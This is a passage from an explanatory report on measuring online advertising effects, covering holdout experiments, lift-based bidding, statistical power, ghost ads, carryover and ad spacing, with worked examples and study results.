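The simple comparison exaggerates the effect more than fivefold. One reason is that ad software targets likely buyers, which makes Nielsen's control groups weak. Another is that people have to be online to see an ad, and those who are online a lot do more online shopping. The holdout group avoids both problems.

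In the retailer's case, better matching brought the estimate fairly close to the truth, but adjustment failed in two other campaigns. In one, the ads raised purchases by 2.5%, but every adjusted estimate was above 1,400%. In the other, the true effect was 3.5%, but all the methods that used more than age and sex gave estimates between −11% and −18%. An advertiser therefore can't correct the usual estimate by subtracting a standard percentage, because it can be too high or too low.

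More data and better algorithms did not solve the problem. *Close Enough?* used 663 Facebook experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user, far more than any advertiser sees. One method matched people on their predicted chance of seeing the ad. A newer method used separate models to predict who would see the ad and who would buy, then looked for a link between what the two models left unexplained. For purchases, the median true lift was 5%, but the newer method estimated 24% and the matching method 64%. The researchers attribute these errors to missing data. Whether someone sees an ad depends on the details of each auction, such as rivals' bids at that moment, and Facebook did not keep those details for the billions of auctions it ran each day.

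In both studies, statistical adjustment gave estimates relatively closer to the true effect for visits to particular web pages than for purchases. Gordon and colleagues explain that hardly anyone finds a campaign's special landing page without seeing the ad, so the choice of comparison group matters less. Brand measures are more like purchases, because many people know a brand without having seen its latest ad. Statistical adjustment is therefore unlikely to work well for brand awareness either.

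Randomising two versions of an ad doesn't by itself show how many conversions either version caused. Burtch and colleagues explain that Meta's A/B tests compare the conversions credited to each version but lack a control group that sees neither.

A more promising use of experiments is to learn from many of them at once. *Ad experiments can help predict which campaigns drive additional sales* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on an analysis of 2,226 Meta experiments, which found that the results of some can help predict how many extra conversions other campaigns produced. An advertiser that cannot run its own holdout test could then estimate its extra conversions using results from campaigns that were tested.

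### Bidding on the difference an ad makes

If the purchase goal rewards software for finding people who would buy anyway, an obvious remedy is to change the bidding rule. Xu, Shao and colleagues (2016), in *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection*, proposed bidding in proportion to the *change* in probability:

*bid = a constant × (probability of buying with the ad − probability without it)*

The example has two people, an advertiser who pays $100 per purchase, and rivals who bid $3.50 for each person. The last column uses a constant of $200 because bids based only on the change in purchase probability would otherwise be too low to beat rivals who still bid on the full probability.

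| | Probability of buying with the ad | Probability without it | Ordinary bid | Lift-based bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 4% | 3% | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Person B | 2% | 0.1% | $2.00 | $3.80 |

Under the ordinary rule, the advertiser wins the auction for A, even though the ad probably won't change whether A buys. Expected purchases are 0.04 from A, who sees the ad, plus 0.001 from B, who doesn't, or 0.041 in total. Under the lift-based rule, the advertiser wins the auction for B instead, and expected purchases are 0.03 from A plus 0.02 from B, or 0.050 in total, which is 22% more for the same $3.50.

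The example also shows that a model could correctly rank A above B in both columns and still choose the wrong person, because the difference between the columns is larger for B. This is a gap in the reasoning of Dalessandro and colleagues at m6d, who argued that site visits should help find incremental purchases because visits probably predict buying both with and without an ad. Their argument about clicks is stronger. Nobody can click on an ad they never see, so clicks cannot help estimate the second column.

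Nobody can observe the same person both seeing and not seeing an ad, so Xu and colleagues estimated lift with a single model. They trained it on random moments in the histories of all users, including people who had seen no ads from the advertiser. For each impression, the model made one prediction using the person's current count of ads seen and another with that count raised by one. The estimated lift was the difference between the two predictions.

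The researchers tested the idea on Yahoo's ad-buying system with five advertisers. They divided users at random into three equal groups. The system made no bids for one group, bid in the ordinary way for another, and bid on lift for the third. Each advertiser gave the same budget to both kinds of bidding for a week, and the researchers counted conversions over three weeks.

| Advertiser | Conversions with no ads | Extra conversions, ordinary bidding | Extra conversions, lift-based bidding | Increase in what Yahoo paid for ad space |
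|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 72 | 184 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 823 | 73 | 157 | 37.8% |
| 3 | 1,438 | 39 | 71 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 1,892 | 124 | 579 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 5,610 | 1,098 | 2,681 | 21.8% |

Lift-based bidding did better than the ordinary rule for every advertiser and produced 2.6 times as many extra conversions overall. The evidence is weak for some advertisers. Counts as large as Advertiser 3's vary by chance by about 50, so neither of its gains is clearly different from zero. For Advertisers 4 and 5, the gap between the methods is far too large to be due to chance. The model estimated lift from ordinary records, which are prone to the errors that Gordon and colleagues found, but the comparison of the bidding methods was randomised, so its result doesn't depend on the model having estimated each person's lift accurately.

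The last column shows why ad-buying firms might refuse to adopt the method. These advertisers paid a fixed price for each conversion credited to Yahoo's system. Credit is usually assigned by *last-touch attribution*, which gives full credit to the firm that showed the last ad before a purchase, even if the person would have bought anyway. Yahoo was credited with the same number of conversions under both kinds of bidding, so its revenue was the same, but it spent 9% more in total on ad space with lift-based bidding.

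The two-person example illustrates the conflict. If the firm earns $100 per credited purchase and each impression costs $3.50, showing the ad to A brings in an expected $4.00, a profit of 50 cents, while showing it to B brings in an expected $2.00, a loss of $1.50. The firm therefore does best by showing ads to people who are already about to buy.

Xu and colleagues conclude that advertisers should pay for the share of each purchase that the ad caused. That share is a quarter for A, whose probability of buying rose from 3% to 4%, and 95% for B. If the advertiser pays $200 for a purchase caused entirely by the ad, A is worth $2.00 to the firm and B is worth $3.80, so the firm now loses money on A and makes 30 cents on B. The advertiser would need a trustworthy estimate of those shares, and the firm should not be the only one calculating them, because they determine how much it is paid.

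Later proposals build on this idea. *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) combines randomised experiments, bidding and the assignment of credit in one system, so that the experiments keep supplying evidence about what the ads cause. *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning under Mixed and Delayed Rewards* (2022) deals with the harder case in which several ads contribute to one purchase and the purchase comes late. Meta now sells a similar option called Incremental Attribution, which is meant to steer ads towards purchases that would not have happened without them, according to Haus' *Meta is changing its attribution settings*.

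### Using these methods for recall and attitude

The argument about bias and variance applies even more strongly to brand goals, because survey answers are scarcer than purchases for most large advertisers. If a few thousand people answer a survey about a campaign that reached ten million, a model trained only on those answers will have high variance, and one trained on a plentiful proxy could easily do better. Dalessandro and colleagues suggest that site visits might be such a proxy and propose checking them against surveys of how people feel about the brand, but they did not do this themselves. They could test proxies for purchases because they knew which browsers had bought something. A similar test for recall would need survey answers from people whose browsing the company had also recorded.

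Site visits may be a poor training target for an advertiser that wants to raise awareness. Most people who visit a shoe shop's website already know the shop, so an ad can make few more of them aware of it. Suppose 80% of keen runners and 20% of other people have heard of the shop, and its ad raises these figures to 82% and 26%. A model trained on visits or purchases would show the ad to the runners, although showing it to the same number of other people would make three times as many people newly aware of the shop. This is a mistake only if some of those other people might buy running shoes.

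Lift-based bidding looks like the better starting point for brand advertisers because it rewards a change in the person, but it requires a record of the outcome for everybody, including people who saw no ad. Recall has no such record, whereas Yahoo had one for conversions because advertisers' websites reported them automatically. Over 90% of those conversions came from people who had recently seen no ad from the advertiser.

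These studies also counted purchases soon after the ad: within a week in the m6d study, during the week of the main Meta experiment, and within three weeks at Yahoo. Even the six-month follow-up would miss a purchase by somebody who remembers the ad when their shoes wear out a year later. The m6d study also excluded products sold only offline, such as cars and most groceries, and Meta's data doesn't include purchases made in physical shops.

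Goodhart's law may apply to site visits too. In the m6d study, people who visited a brand's website resembled people who bought from it, but the extra visitors that an optimiser attracts might be less interested. Only experiments that count both visits and sales can show how many of those extra visitors go on to buy.

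## Sparse and delayed effects: 432 experiments on Google's display network

An experiment that counts sales needs a great many people, because few people who see an ad buy anything soon afterwards and most of those would have bought without it. Statisticians plan for this by choosing a *power*, the probability that the experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With the usual choices of 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm,

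*people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²*

Here *p* is the share of people who buy without the ad, and *d* is how much the ad adds to that share. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose 0.1% of people buy from the shoe shop in a fortnight, and its ad raises this by a twentieth, to 0.105%. Then *p* is 0.001 and *d* is 0.00005, so the shop needs about 6.3 million people in each group.

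Because the formula squares *d*, an effect half as large needs four times as many people. These are the results for some other invented cases.

| Outcome | Share without the ad | Relative lift | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 0.1% | 5% | 6.3 million |
| Purchase | 0.1% | 10% | 1.6 million |
| Purchase | 1% | 5% | 620,000 |
| Site visit | 2% | 17% | 27,000 |
| Ad recall (ad B from the first section) | 20% | 20% | 1,600 |

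Recall looks easy to measure by comparison, but each of those 1,600 people has to answer a survey.

### Twenty-five experiments at Yahoo

Measuring revenue is harder than counting buyers, because the amounts people spend also vary. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments at Yahoo in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on ads. Most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot, so for the median retail campaign the standard deviation of sales per person was almost ten times the mean.

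Lewis and Rao wanted to measure *return on investment*, the profit an ad generates as a percentage of its cost. An ad that does nothing has a return of −100%, and one that breaks even has a return of 0%. Lewis and Rao calculated how many of the 25 experiments were large enough to answer three questions.

| Question | Returns the experiment must tell apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the ads do anything? | −100% and 0% | Ten experiments were large enough to be reliable. Nine would probably have missed the effect of a break-even campaign. |
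| Were they worth the money? | 0% and 50% | Three were large enough. The median experiment needed to be 9 times larger. |
| Did they earn an ordinary good return? | 0% and 10% | None was large enough. The median retail experiment needed to be 61 times larger, and the median financial one 1,241 times. |

In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao reported that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with an estimated return of 20% could therefore not rule out a loss of 30% or a gain of 70%.

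To show that a bigger budget would not solve the problem, Lewis and Rao imagined a company that could choose at random which half of the Super Bowl's 100 million viewers saw its ad. They calculated that the company would need annual revenue of at least $2.08 billion to afford the ad. But with a 50% gross margin, it would need revenue below $1.73 billion to distinguish a 5% return from zero, because the same profit is harder to detect against larger sales, so no company meets both conditions. At a 25% margin, the upper limit rises to $3.4 billion, and a few companies would qualify. Lewis and Rao add that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, whose sales an ad can raise by a much larger percentage.

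Adjusting for past purchases, which predict later ones, can remove up to half of the variation in sales. Removing half is as good as doubling the number of people in the experiment, but a retailer that needs 61 times as many people would still have far too few.

In a 2007 test described by Lewis and colleagues, a retailer advertised on Yahoo to 1.3 million of its existing customers and withheld the ads from another 300,000. Sales were nearly 5% higher in the group that could see the ads, which would mean a return of nearly 100%, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the ads had only broken even, the test would have had a 21% chance of detecting any effect.

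The researchers then compared how purchases changed over time among people who saw the ads and people who did not. This gave a similar estimate with less noise, though it assumes that purchases in both groups would have changed in the same way without the ads. By this method, 93% of the extra sales were in physical shops, and 78% came from people who never clicked on the ads. An optimiser that learned only from clicks or online purchases would have missed most of these extra sales.

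### Why waiting longer can make an effect harder to detect

Counting sales for longer captures more of an ad's effect but also more unrelated buying. Suppose an ad raises sales by 5% in the first week, and the effect halves every week after that. If ordinary sales vary independently and by the same amount each week, the noise in the total grows with the square root of the number of weeks.

| Weeks counted | Total effect, as a percentage of one week's sales | Effect divided by noise, compared with stopping after one week |
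|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 0.70 |
| 52 | 10.0 | 0.28 |

Measuring for a full year captures twice the effect of the first week, but requires 13 times as many people for the same relative precision. Lewis and Rao's rule of thumb is to stop measuring when the next week's effect would be smaller than about half the average of the weeks before, because including it would make the result less certain. In their example, an ad raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, so a third week is worth including only if its effect is at least 1.75%.

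This is a particular problem for brand ads. A brand ad that raised sales by 0.5% every week for a year would add 2.6 times as many sales in total as the ad in the table. But its first-week effect would be a tenth as large, so a one-week experiment would need 100 times as many people to detect it. Even after a year, the brand ad's effect would be harder to distinguish from noise than the other ad's effect after one week. An advertiser that has to choose between them on early evidence will tend to choose the ad that works faster.

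### Finding the people who would have seen the ad

Pooling many experiments can make results informative even when each is too noisy on its own. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) pooled 432 experiments by 431 advertisers on the Google Display Network, through which Google places ads on about 2 million websites. The experiments ran in the summer of 2015, lasted 20 days on average, and produced 2.2 billion observations, each representing one user in one experiment. Nubbemeyer worked for Google, which supplied the results but no information about the advertisers or their ads.

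Each experiment put 70% of users in a group that could see the ad and 30% in a holdout group that could not. Many people in the first group never saw the ad, because they did not visit the right websites or because other ads won the auctions. Including them in the comparison adds noise but no effect. If only 3% of a group sees the ad, comparing the whole groups requires about 33 times as many people as comparing only those 3% with their counterparts in the holdout group. To identify those counterparts, researchers have to work out who in the holdout group would have seen the ad.

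The traditional solution was to show the holdout group a charity's ad and compare the people who saw it with those in the treatment group who saw the advertiser's ad. Showing the charity's ad costs money, and if the platform optimises delivery, the comparison fails because of the divergent delivery that Braun and Schwartz describe. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) gives the example of software that shows an ad for Christian Louboutin shoes to fashion lovers and a charity ad about rescuing sea turtles to nature lovers.

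A *ghost ad* is a record that a person in the holdout group would have seen the ad. The person sees whichever ad comes next in the auction, as in Meta's lift tests. Google could not use this method directly, because the websites in its network can refuse an ad that Google sends them, for example if it bids less than a secret minimum price. Google would know which people in the first group really saw the ad, but in the holdout it would know only for whom it would have *sent* the ad. *Predicted ghost ads* avoid this mismatch by using the same prediction for both groups:

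1. Before each real auction, Google runs a simulated one that includes the advertiser's ad, whichever group the user is in. If the ad wins, Google records a predicted ghost ad.
2. Google then runs the real auction. It leaves the advertiser's ad out if the user is in the holdout group.
3. Researchers compare users with at least one predicted ghost ad in the two groups. They ignore anything those users did before the first one, since the ad could not have caused it.
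4. They divide the difference by the share of predicted users in the first group who really saw the ad.

In a trial with an online sports retailer, 99.9% of the users predicted to see the ad in the first group saw it. The prediction missed 3.2% of the people who saw the ad, but those people received only 0.2% of the impressions. Across the 432 experiments, the researchers checked the method against a comparison of whole groups. The two results disagreed in about 5% of cases, as often as chance would produce, and in those cases they used the whole-group result.

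### Lifts in visits and conversions

Advertisers chose which pages of their websites counted as conversions. Most experiments recorded only visits or only conversions.

| | Site visits | Conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experiments | 347 | 184 |
| Median lift | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| Range covering the middle 80% of experiments | −1.1% to 213.6% | −8.9% to 83.4% |
| Significantly positive | 195 | 53 |
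| Significantly negative | 7 | 4 |

If the ads had done nothing, chance would have produced about 9 significantly positive results for visits and 5 for conversions. The ads clearly worked on average, but 71% of the conversion experiments showed no significant gain, even though they averaged 5.8 million people each. The wide ranges partly reflect this noise and partly reflect real differences, since an ad can easily triple visits to a little-known website.

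The advertisers had asked Google's sales staff for an experiment, so they may not be typical, but Facebook experiments from 2019 and 2020 show a similar pattern. *Close Enough?* reports a median lift of 28% for early steps such as viewing a page, 19% for intermediate steps such as adding a product to a basket, and 6% for final steps such as a purchase or registration. About 60% of the results for final steps were statistically significant, twice the share at Google. The Facebook experiments each had at least a million people in the group that could see the ads and at least 5,000 conversions, so their effects were among the easiest to measure.

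### Extra visits are worth less than ordinary visits

Many companies can count visits to their website but cannot connect ads to purchases, so they might assume that a 10% lift in visits means a 10% lift in sales. Johnson and colleagues tested this assumption in 69 experiments that recorded both visits and conversions and had a reasonably clear effect on visits. They divided the lift in conversions by the lift in visits, so a ratio of 1 would mean that both rose by the same percentage.

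The median ratio was 0.58, or 0.51 when counting people instead of visits and conversions. A 10% lift in visits therefore typically came with a 5% or 6% lift in conversions. A ratio of 0.58 also means that visits caused by an ad lead to a conversion a little over half as often as ordinary visits do.

Suppose the shoe shop normally gets 1,000 visits and 200 purchases, makes $50 on each purchase, and runs an ad that adds 100 visits. A manager who assumes that a fifth of the new visits lead to purchases will expect 20 more purchases and pay up to $1,000 for the ad. At the median ratio, purchases rise by 5.8%, or about 12, so the ad is worth only about $580.

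Extra visitors probably convert less often because they were less interested to begin with. Someone who needed an ad to visit the shop's website is less likely to be looking for shoes than someone who typed in the address. Johnson and colleagues also mention that bots visit websites but seldom buy, and that some advertisers may not have been trying to raise the conversions the study counted. Their selection of experiments could also have lowered the ratio slightly, because requiring a reasonably clear lift in visits favoured campaigns whose visits happened to come out high.

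The ratio varied widely between campaigns, with the middle half running from about 0.05 to 1.06. If it were the same for every campaign, an optimiser could still use visits to rank ads, and the advertiser would only need to adjust the budget. Much of the variation is noise in the conversion counts, but if even part of it is real, an ad that attracts more visitors can produce fewer sales, which limits Dalessandro and colleagues' case for training software on site visits.

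### What happened after the campaigns ended

For 89 of the experiments, Johnson and colleagues had enough data to follow site visits for 28 days after the campaign. Carryover, measured as a percentage of the lift during the campaign, averaged 16.4% after they dropped the most extreme results. At that rate, a campaign that brought in 1,000 extra visits while it ran would bring in another 164 over the next four weeks. The median was only 2.9%. For the number of people who visited at least once, the average was 6.2% and the median was zero.

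Marketing researchers usually describe carryover with the *adstock* model, in which the effect of past advertising shrinks by a constant factor each period:

*effect j days after the campaign = effect at the end of the campaign × δʲ*

The adstock model assumes that an ad's effect is multiplied each day by a constant factor δ ("delta") between 0 and 1. Marketing mix models, which divide a company's sales among its advertising channels, commonly rely on this assumption. Johnson and colleagues fitted the model to the campaigns with positive carryover in visits, and by one standard criterion it did better than a straight line in 48% of them. In those campaigns the median δ was 0.77, which gives a half-life of about 2.7 days. After a week, 16% of the daily effect remains, and after two weeks less than 3%. By another criterion, the adstock model did better in 56% of the campaigns, with a median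 δ of 0.84 and a half-life of four days.

The adstock model cannot describe negative carryover, which many campaigns seemed to have. Johnson and colleagues, in what they call a preliminary analysis, sorted the campaigns by whether the running total of extra visits rose or fell over the 28 days.

| Carryover | Site visits | People who visited at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 58% | 38% |
| Negative | 32% | 45% |
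| No significant trend | 10% | 17% |

Negative carryover means that the group that saw the ads visited less than the holdout group after the campaign. The ads probably brought visits forward. A runner who was going to look at shoes next week sees an ad and looks today, so the campaign gets credit for a visit that would have happened anyway. The figures for people are more negative partly because the study counted each person only once, so anyone the ad brought in early couldn't appear as a new visitor later.

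The table probably overstates how many campaigns had real carryover. Each day's total includes all the noise from earlier days, so the line can drift up or down for weeks even if the ad has no further effect. An ordinary trend test often gives a false positive in such cases. But noise alone would produce as many falling lines as rising ones, so the excess of positive results for visits is some evidence of real carryover, as is the positive average.

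### What an optimiser learns in a day

Suppose the shoe shop is testing two ads, one with a CTR of 0.5% and the other 0.4%, and shows each to 50,000 new people a day. By the formula at the start of this section, the optimiser needs about 70,000 people per ad to tell them apart reliably, which takes a day and a half.

If one ad raises purchases by 8% and the other by 4%, from the same 0.1% as before, the first is twice as effective. But the people who see each ad make only about 50 purchases a day, nearly all of which they would have made anyway. The optimiser therefore needs 10.4 million people per ad, or about seven months, to find the better one. By then the shop will probably have replaced both ads, since advertisers change their ads often to keep people from tiring of them. Lewis and colleagues write that even rarer events, such as one account sign-up per 300,000 attempts, would not be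 unusual for automated systems, and they expect such systems to learn slowly from them.

Optimisers can learn faster by using data from other campaigns to predict who will buy. Those data are less useful for finding people who buy *because* of an ad. To find these people, Lewis and colleagues propose building small randomised experiments into the bidding software. They add that ad exchanges would have to report what happened to people whose auctions the advertiser deliberately lost.

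An optimiser that stops counting when the campaign ends also misses the ads' later effects, or carryover. This hardly matters for the median campaign at Google, where the carryover in visits was only 2.9%. If every campaign had the average carryover of 16%, the advertiser would spend somewhat too little overall but would still choose the right ads.

The differences between campaigns are a bigger concern, with carryover ranging from −46.9% at the 10th percentile to 97.1% at the 90th. Suppose one ad brings in 1,000 extra visits during its campaign and another brings in 700. If the first has the low carryover and the second the high one, their totals after four weeks are 531 and 1,380, but the optimiser would have allocated the budget to the first ad. These percentiles include a lot of noise, so real reversals this large are probably uncommon, and the optimiser could not reliably identify them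 even if it waited four weeks.

### Four weeks of visits and a year of memory

These results provide little evidence about how long people remember a brand. The study had no survey data, and it followed website visits for only four weeks, which is too short to capture most of an effect that fades slowly. If the daily factor were 0.99 instead of 0.77, the half-life would be 69 days, and only a quarter of the carryover would arrive within 28 days.

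The study could also lose track of people because it identified them by cookies. Anyone who deleted their cookies or bought on another device looked like a new person, which makes carryover look smaller than it is. *Inferno* (Johnson, 2023), a guide to display-ad experiments, still lists low statistical power and identities split across devices among the main challenges.

Some advertising effects last longer than those in Google's display experiments. Johnson and colleagues cite older experiments on 42 television campaigns, each a year long, in which the extra sales over the following two years roughly equalled those during the campaign. Those campaigns had all raised sales while they ran, so the average for television is probably lower. They suggest that people may pay less attention to online display ads, and that these ads may be less suited to building a brand. They also cite an experiment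 with restaurant search ads in which about 90% of the effect carried over from one week to the next, a half-life of six and a half weeks.

More recently, the Meta experiment by Wernerfelt and colleagues found extra customers in a single week six months later, although further ads in the meantime may have contributed. *Lengthen your attribution window* (Qin, 2023), a study from Amazon, reports that brands typically judge the return on their ads within 14 days or less, which may undervalue ads meant to raise awareness. Amazon sells such ads and so benefits from longer windows, but the arithmetic supports the concern, because with a daily factor of 0.99, only 13% of an ad's carryover arrives in the first 14 days.

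## Repeated exposure: experiments on ad spacing and on the number of ads

An impression's effect on memory seems to depend on the impressions before and after it, which makes it hard to credit any single one with a result. A fifth impression in one evening probably adds little to the fourth, while the same impression a week later may revive something half forgotten. The adstock model instead assumes that each impression fades at the same rate whatever the person saw before it.

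Suppose one showing of the shoe shop's ad raises recall by 2 percentage points and two showings raise it by 3. Removing one of the two would lower recall by 1 point, so if each showing is credited with the recall that would be lost without it, the credits total only 2 of the 3 points. The credits can also exceed the real effect. If one showing has no effect but two raise recall by 4 points, removing either one would lose all 4, so the credits total 8.

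*Frequency* is the number of times a person sees an ad in a given period. *Wear-in* is the stage when repetition makes an ad more effective, and *wear-out* is the later stage when more showings add little or put people off. The timing of both may vary by type of ad. Nieman Lab reported on a study of mobile ads by the publisher Schibsted. Elaborate "rich media" ads were associated with worse results after two exposures, while plain images did better the more often people saw them. This was a survey correlation, and people who see an ad often may differ from those who see it once.

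Advertisers usually control repetition with a *frequency cap*, a limit such as ten showings per person per week. The cap doesn't control spacing, since an optimiser can deliver all ten showings in one evening.

### Ad spacing on a restaurant search site

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered in 1885 that people learn better from repetitions spread over time than from the same number close together. *The Spacing Effects of Multiple Exposures on Memory*, by Sawyer, Janiszewski and Noel, analyses many laboratory experiments in verbal learning and marketing and calls this *spacing effect* undisputed. However, participants in a laboratory usually have to look at the material, while people who come across a banner ad in daily life can ignore it.

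Sahni (2015), in *Effect of temporal spacing between advertising exposures*, tested ad spacing on real customers of a large Indian restaurant search site. The figures here come from an earlier draft of the same title (Sahni, 2011). The draft covers 11 experiments, each using ads for a different restaurant, with 211,135 users between August and November 2010. Ten of the restaurants had never advertised on the site, so users could not remember earlier banners for them there.

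Each time a person visited the site, the software randomly selected either ads for the restaurant or an unrelated banner. About a fifth of visits had only the banner. In the other visits, each page had a random chance of showing the ad. Two people who came every Monday could therefore see different numbers of ads at different intervals.

On a first visit, the ads raised the share of people who opened the restaurant's page from 1.6% to 1.85%, and the share who looked up its phone number from 0.23% to 0.34%. The ads' click-through rate was 0.5%, twice the 0.25-percentage-point increase in page visits, so clicks were a poor guide even to this immediate effect.

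Later ads had less effect on people who had already seen several. Sahni estimated that showing five ads instead of none on a second visit raised the chance of opening the restaurant's page by 1.5 percentage points for people who had seen no ads on the first visit, but by only 0.5 points for people who had seen five.

To look for a spacing effect, Sahni took people who saw at least three ads on their second visit and checked what they did on their third. About 2.5% opened the restaurant's page if their first two visits were within a week of each other, compared with 4.4% if the gap was longer. The difference was statistically significant, but people chose when to return, so it doesn't establish that spacing was the cause. Frequent visitors might like to try a new restaurant each time.

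Sahni used a regression to account for the number of ads on each visit and the time between visits. When the first two visits were no more than 15 days apart, a longer gap made the ads on the second visit more effective. The estimate stayed about the same size, but was less precise, after Sahni excluded people who had already looked at the restaurant or a close substitute.

The evidence still comes from few people. Only 11% of users returned, and the people in this comparison made 763 visits to the site in the data Sahni used to fit the models below. At the rates above, that implies between 19 and 34 visits to the restaurant's page.

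### A memory model in which recent ads weaken the next one

Sahni explains the result with a model of memory from ACT-R, a theory of the mind that education researchers have also used to schedule practice. In a simplified form,

*strength left by an ad = (days since the ad)⁻ᵈ*

*d = b + c × strength left by earlier ads when this ad appears*

Here *d* sets how fast the memory of an ad fades, and *b* and *c* are positive constants. The better the person still remembers the previous ad, the larger *d* is and the faster the memory of the new ad fades. Setting *c* to zero removes the spacing effect.

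This table uses invented values of 0.5 for both constants. It shows how much memory remains ten days after the second of two ads.

| Days between the two ads | Left from the first ad | Left from the second ad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 60 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Showing the first ad a week earlier weakens its remaining effect but doubles that of the second. With a 60-day gap, the second ad's effect lasts even longer, but the person has forgotten too much of the first ad. In the adstock model, showing the first ad earlier can only reduce the total remaining effect.

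Sahni tested the idea by fitting an adstock model and then letting the rate at which an ad's effect fades depend on earlier ads. In the more flexible versions, the estimated effect faded faster after recent ads, as the memory theory predicts. The fit barely improved overall, since about three-quarters of the observations came from people with only two visits, for whom spacing could not matter. The new model was better than the original at predicting the behaviour of people whom Sahni had left out of the fitting because they had visits only a day apart. Sahni explains these users' behaviour by memory but did not measure their memory directly.

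### How bidding on clicks can bunch impressions

In this example, the shoe shop can reach a runner on three days, and the runner will choose new shoes on day 19. The runner becomes more interested in running on day 8, after signing up for a race. A click is worth $2 to the shop, rivals bid 0.9 cents per impression, and the optimiser uses the ordinary bidding rule.

| Day | Predicted chance of a click | Bid | Result |
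|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.8 cents | Loses |
| 8 | 0.5% | 1.0 cents | Wins |
| 9 | 0.6% | 1.2 cents | Wins |

The optimiser buys ads on days 8 and 9, which bring 11 clicks for every 1,000 runners like this one. Ads on days 1 and 9 would have cost the same and brought 10 clicks, so the optimiser made the right choice for clicks. But according to the memory table, the combined strength of its two ads on day 19 is 0.40, about a tenth less than the 0.45 for ads eight days apart.

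The day 9 ad has the same predicted chance of a click in both schedules. Its effect on memory is twice as large if the other ad ran on day 1, but clicks on day 9 don't measure this difference. A better optimiser might predict fewer clicks from someone who saw the ad the day before, and so bid less on day 9. That would reduce the bunching, but it would not make the optimiser buy the day 1 ad, because part of that ad's benefit is that it makes a later ad more effective.

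Even with a spacing effect, concentrating ads in one week can be more profitable than spreading them over a month. Sahni simulated a customer who views ten pages of the site in each of four weeks, with a profit of $10 per visit to the restaurant's page and a cost of 10 cents per impression. Under the adstock model, the most profitable schedule was up to seven ads a week in three of the weeks, or 21 impressions. Under the model with the spacing effect, it was ten ads in one week and none in the others, because the effect of later ads fades too fast to recover their cost within the month. The calculation ignores profit after the fourth week, and a longer horizon could favour a second burst.

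### An ad whose effect faded and came back

A more recent experiment by Sahni and Yifan Yang suggests that memory also depends on rivals' ads. *Why Even Well-Known Brands Can’t Stop Advertising* (Walsh, 2026) reports that they selected more than 325,000 visitors to a popular website on a single day. Three-quarters saw a banner for a well-known car insurer and the rest saw a public service announcement. The banner raised the share who visited the insurer's website that day from 0.2% to 0.8%.

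The effect faded within days and later returned. The extra visits over the next three months added up to as many as on the first day, so an optimiser that counted only the first day would have missed half the total. The later half is probably less certain because its window is longer, but an effect that fades and returns is hard to fit into an adstock model. It may have followed this pattern because people think about car insurance only when their policy comes up for renewal.

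Visits to competing insurers did not change on the day of the ad but fell by 11% the day after. Sahni and Yang think the banner made people less likely to remember the rivals. The banner also had a larger effect where competitors had advertised on television in the weeks before, perhaps because those ads had made people less likely to remember the insurer. If so, the value of an impression depends partly on competitors' ads that the advertiser's software has no record of.

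### How Google measured ads blindness

Repetition can also change how people treat ads in general. Google uses the term *ads blindness* for a fall in people's tendency to click on search ads after experience with them, and *ads sightedness* for a rise. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured these changes.

An ordinary A/B test mixes the immediate effect of a change with the effect of what users learn over time. Adding ads to a page changes the number of clicks at once, before users have learned anything, and this immediate effect varies with the season and with updates to the system. The learned effect is often much smaller, so even a slight variation in the immediate effect can hide it. The team found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model, so they changed the design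 of the experiment.

The basic method is to show two groups different ads for several months and then show both groups the same ads. If one group then clicks less, the earlier ads must be the cause, because nothing else differs between the groups. The drawback is that the team learns nothing until those months are over.

To track the learning as it happens, the team added another group, made up each day of a new random set of people who normally see the old version of the page. They see the new version for that day only. Because they see the same kind of page that day as people who have had the new version for months, any difference between the two groups comes from past exposure. The example below applies this comparison to an invented change that increases the number of ads per 100 searches from 100 to 130.

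| Group | Ads per 100 searches today | Past experience | CTR | Clicks per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | Old version | 5.0% | 5.0 |
| New version for one day | 130 | Old version | 4.0% | 5.2 |
| New version for months | 130 | New version | 3.6% | 4.7 |

CTR falls from 5.0% to 4.0% immediately, then to 3.6% as users learn to click less often. A one-day test would show 4% more clicks, so a manager would launch the change. After a few months, Google would be getting 6% fewer clicks than before the change.

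Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve close to

*learned effect after t days = final effect × (1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ)*

The same learning rate *k* fitted all ten reasonably well. If half the learning took 30 days, for example, a two-week test would capture 28% of the final effect and a 90-day test would capture 88%. The team's studies usually lasted about three months, so even Google had few results for building a forecasting model.

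In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the same researchers conclude that people learn to click on or ignore ads based on the quality of the ads they have already seen or clicked. They measured quality by how relevant the ad was and how good the page it linked to was. A misleading ad may therefore get a click today but make the person less likely to click on the next advertiser's ad.

In 2011, Google acted on the findings by changing the formula that ranks ads in its search auction. The new formula included the long-term effect of showing each ad, which gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. The findings also led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business, but give no revenue figures.

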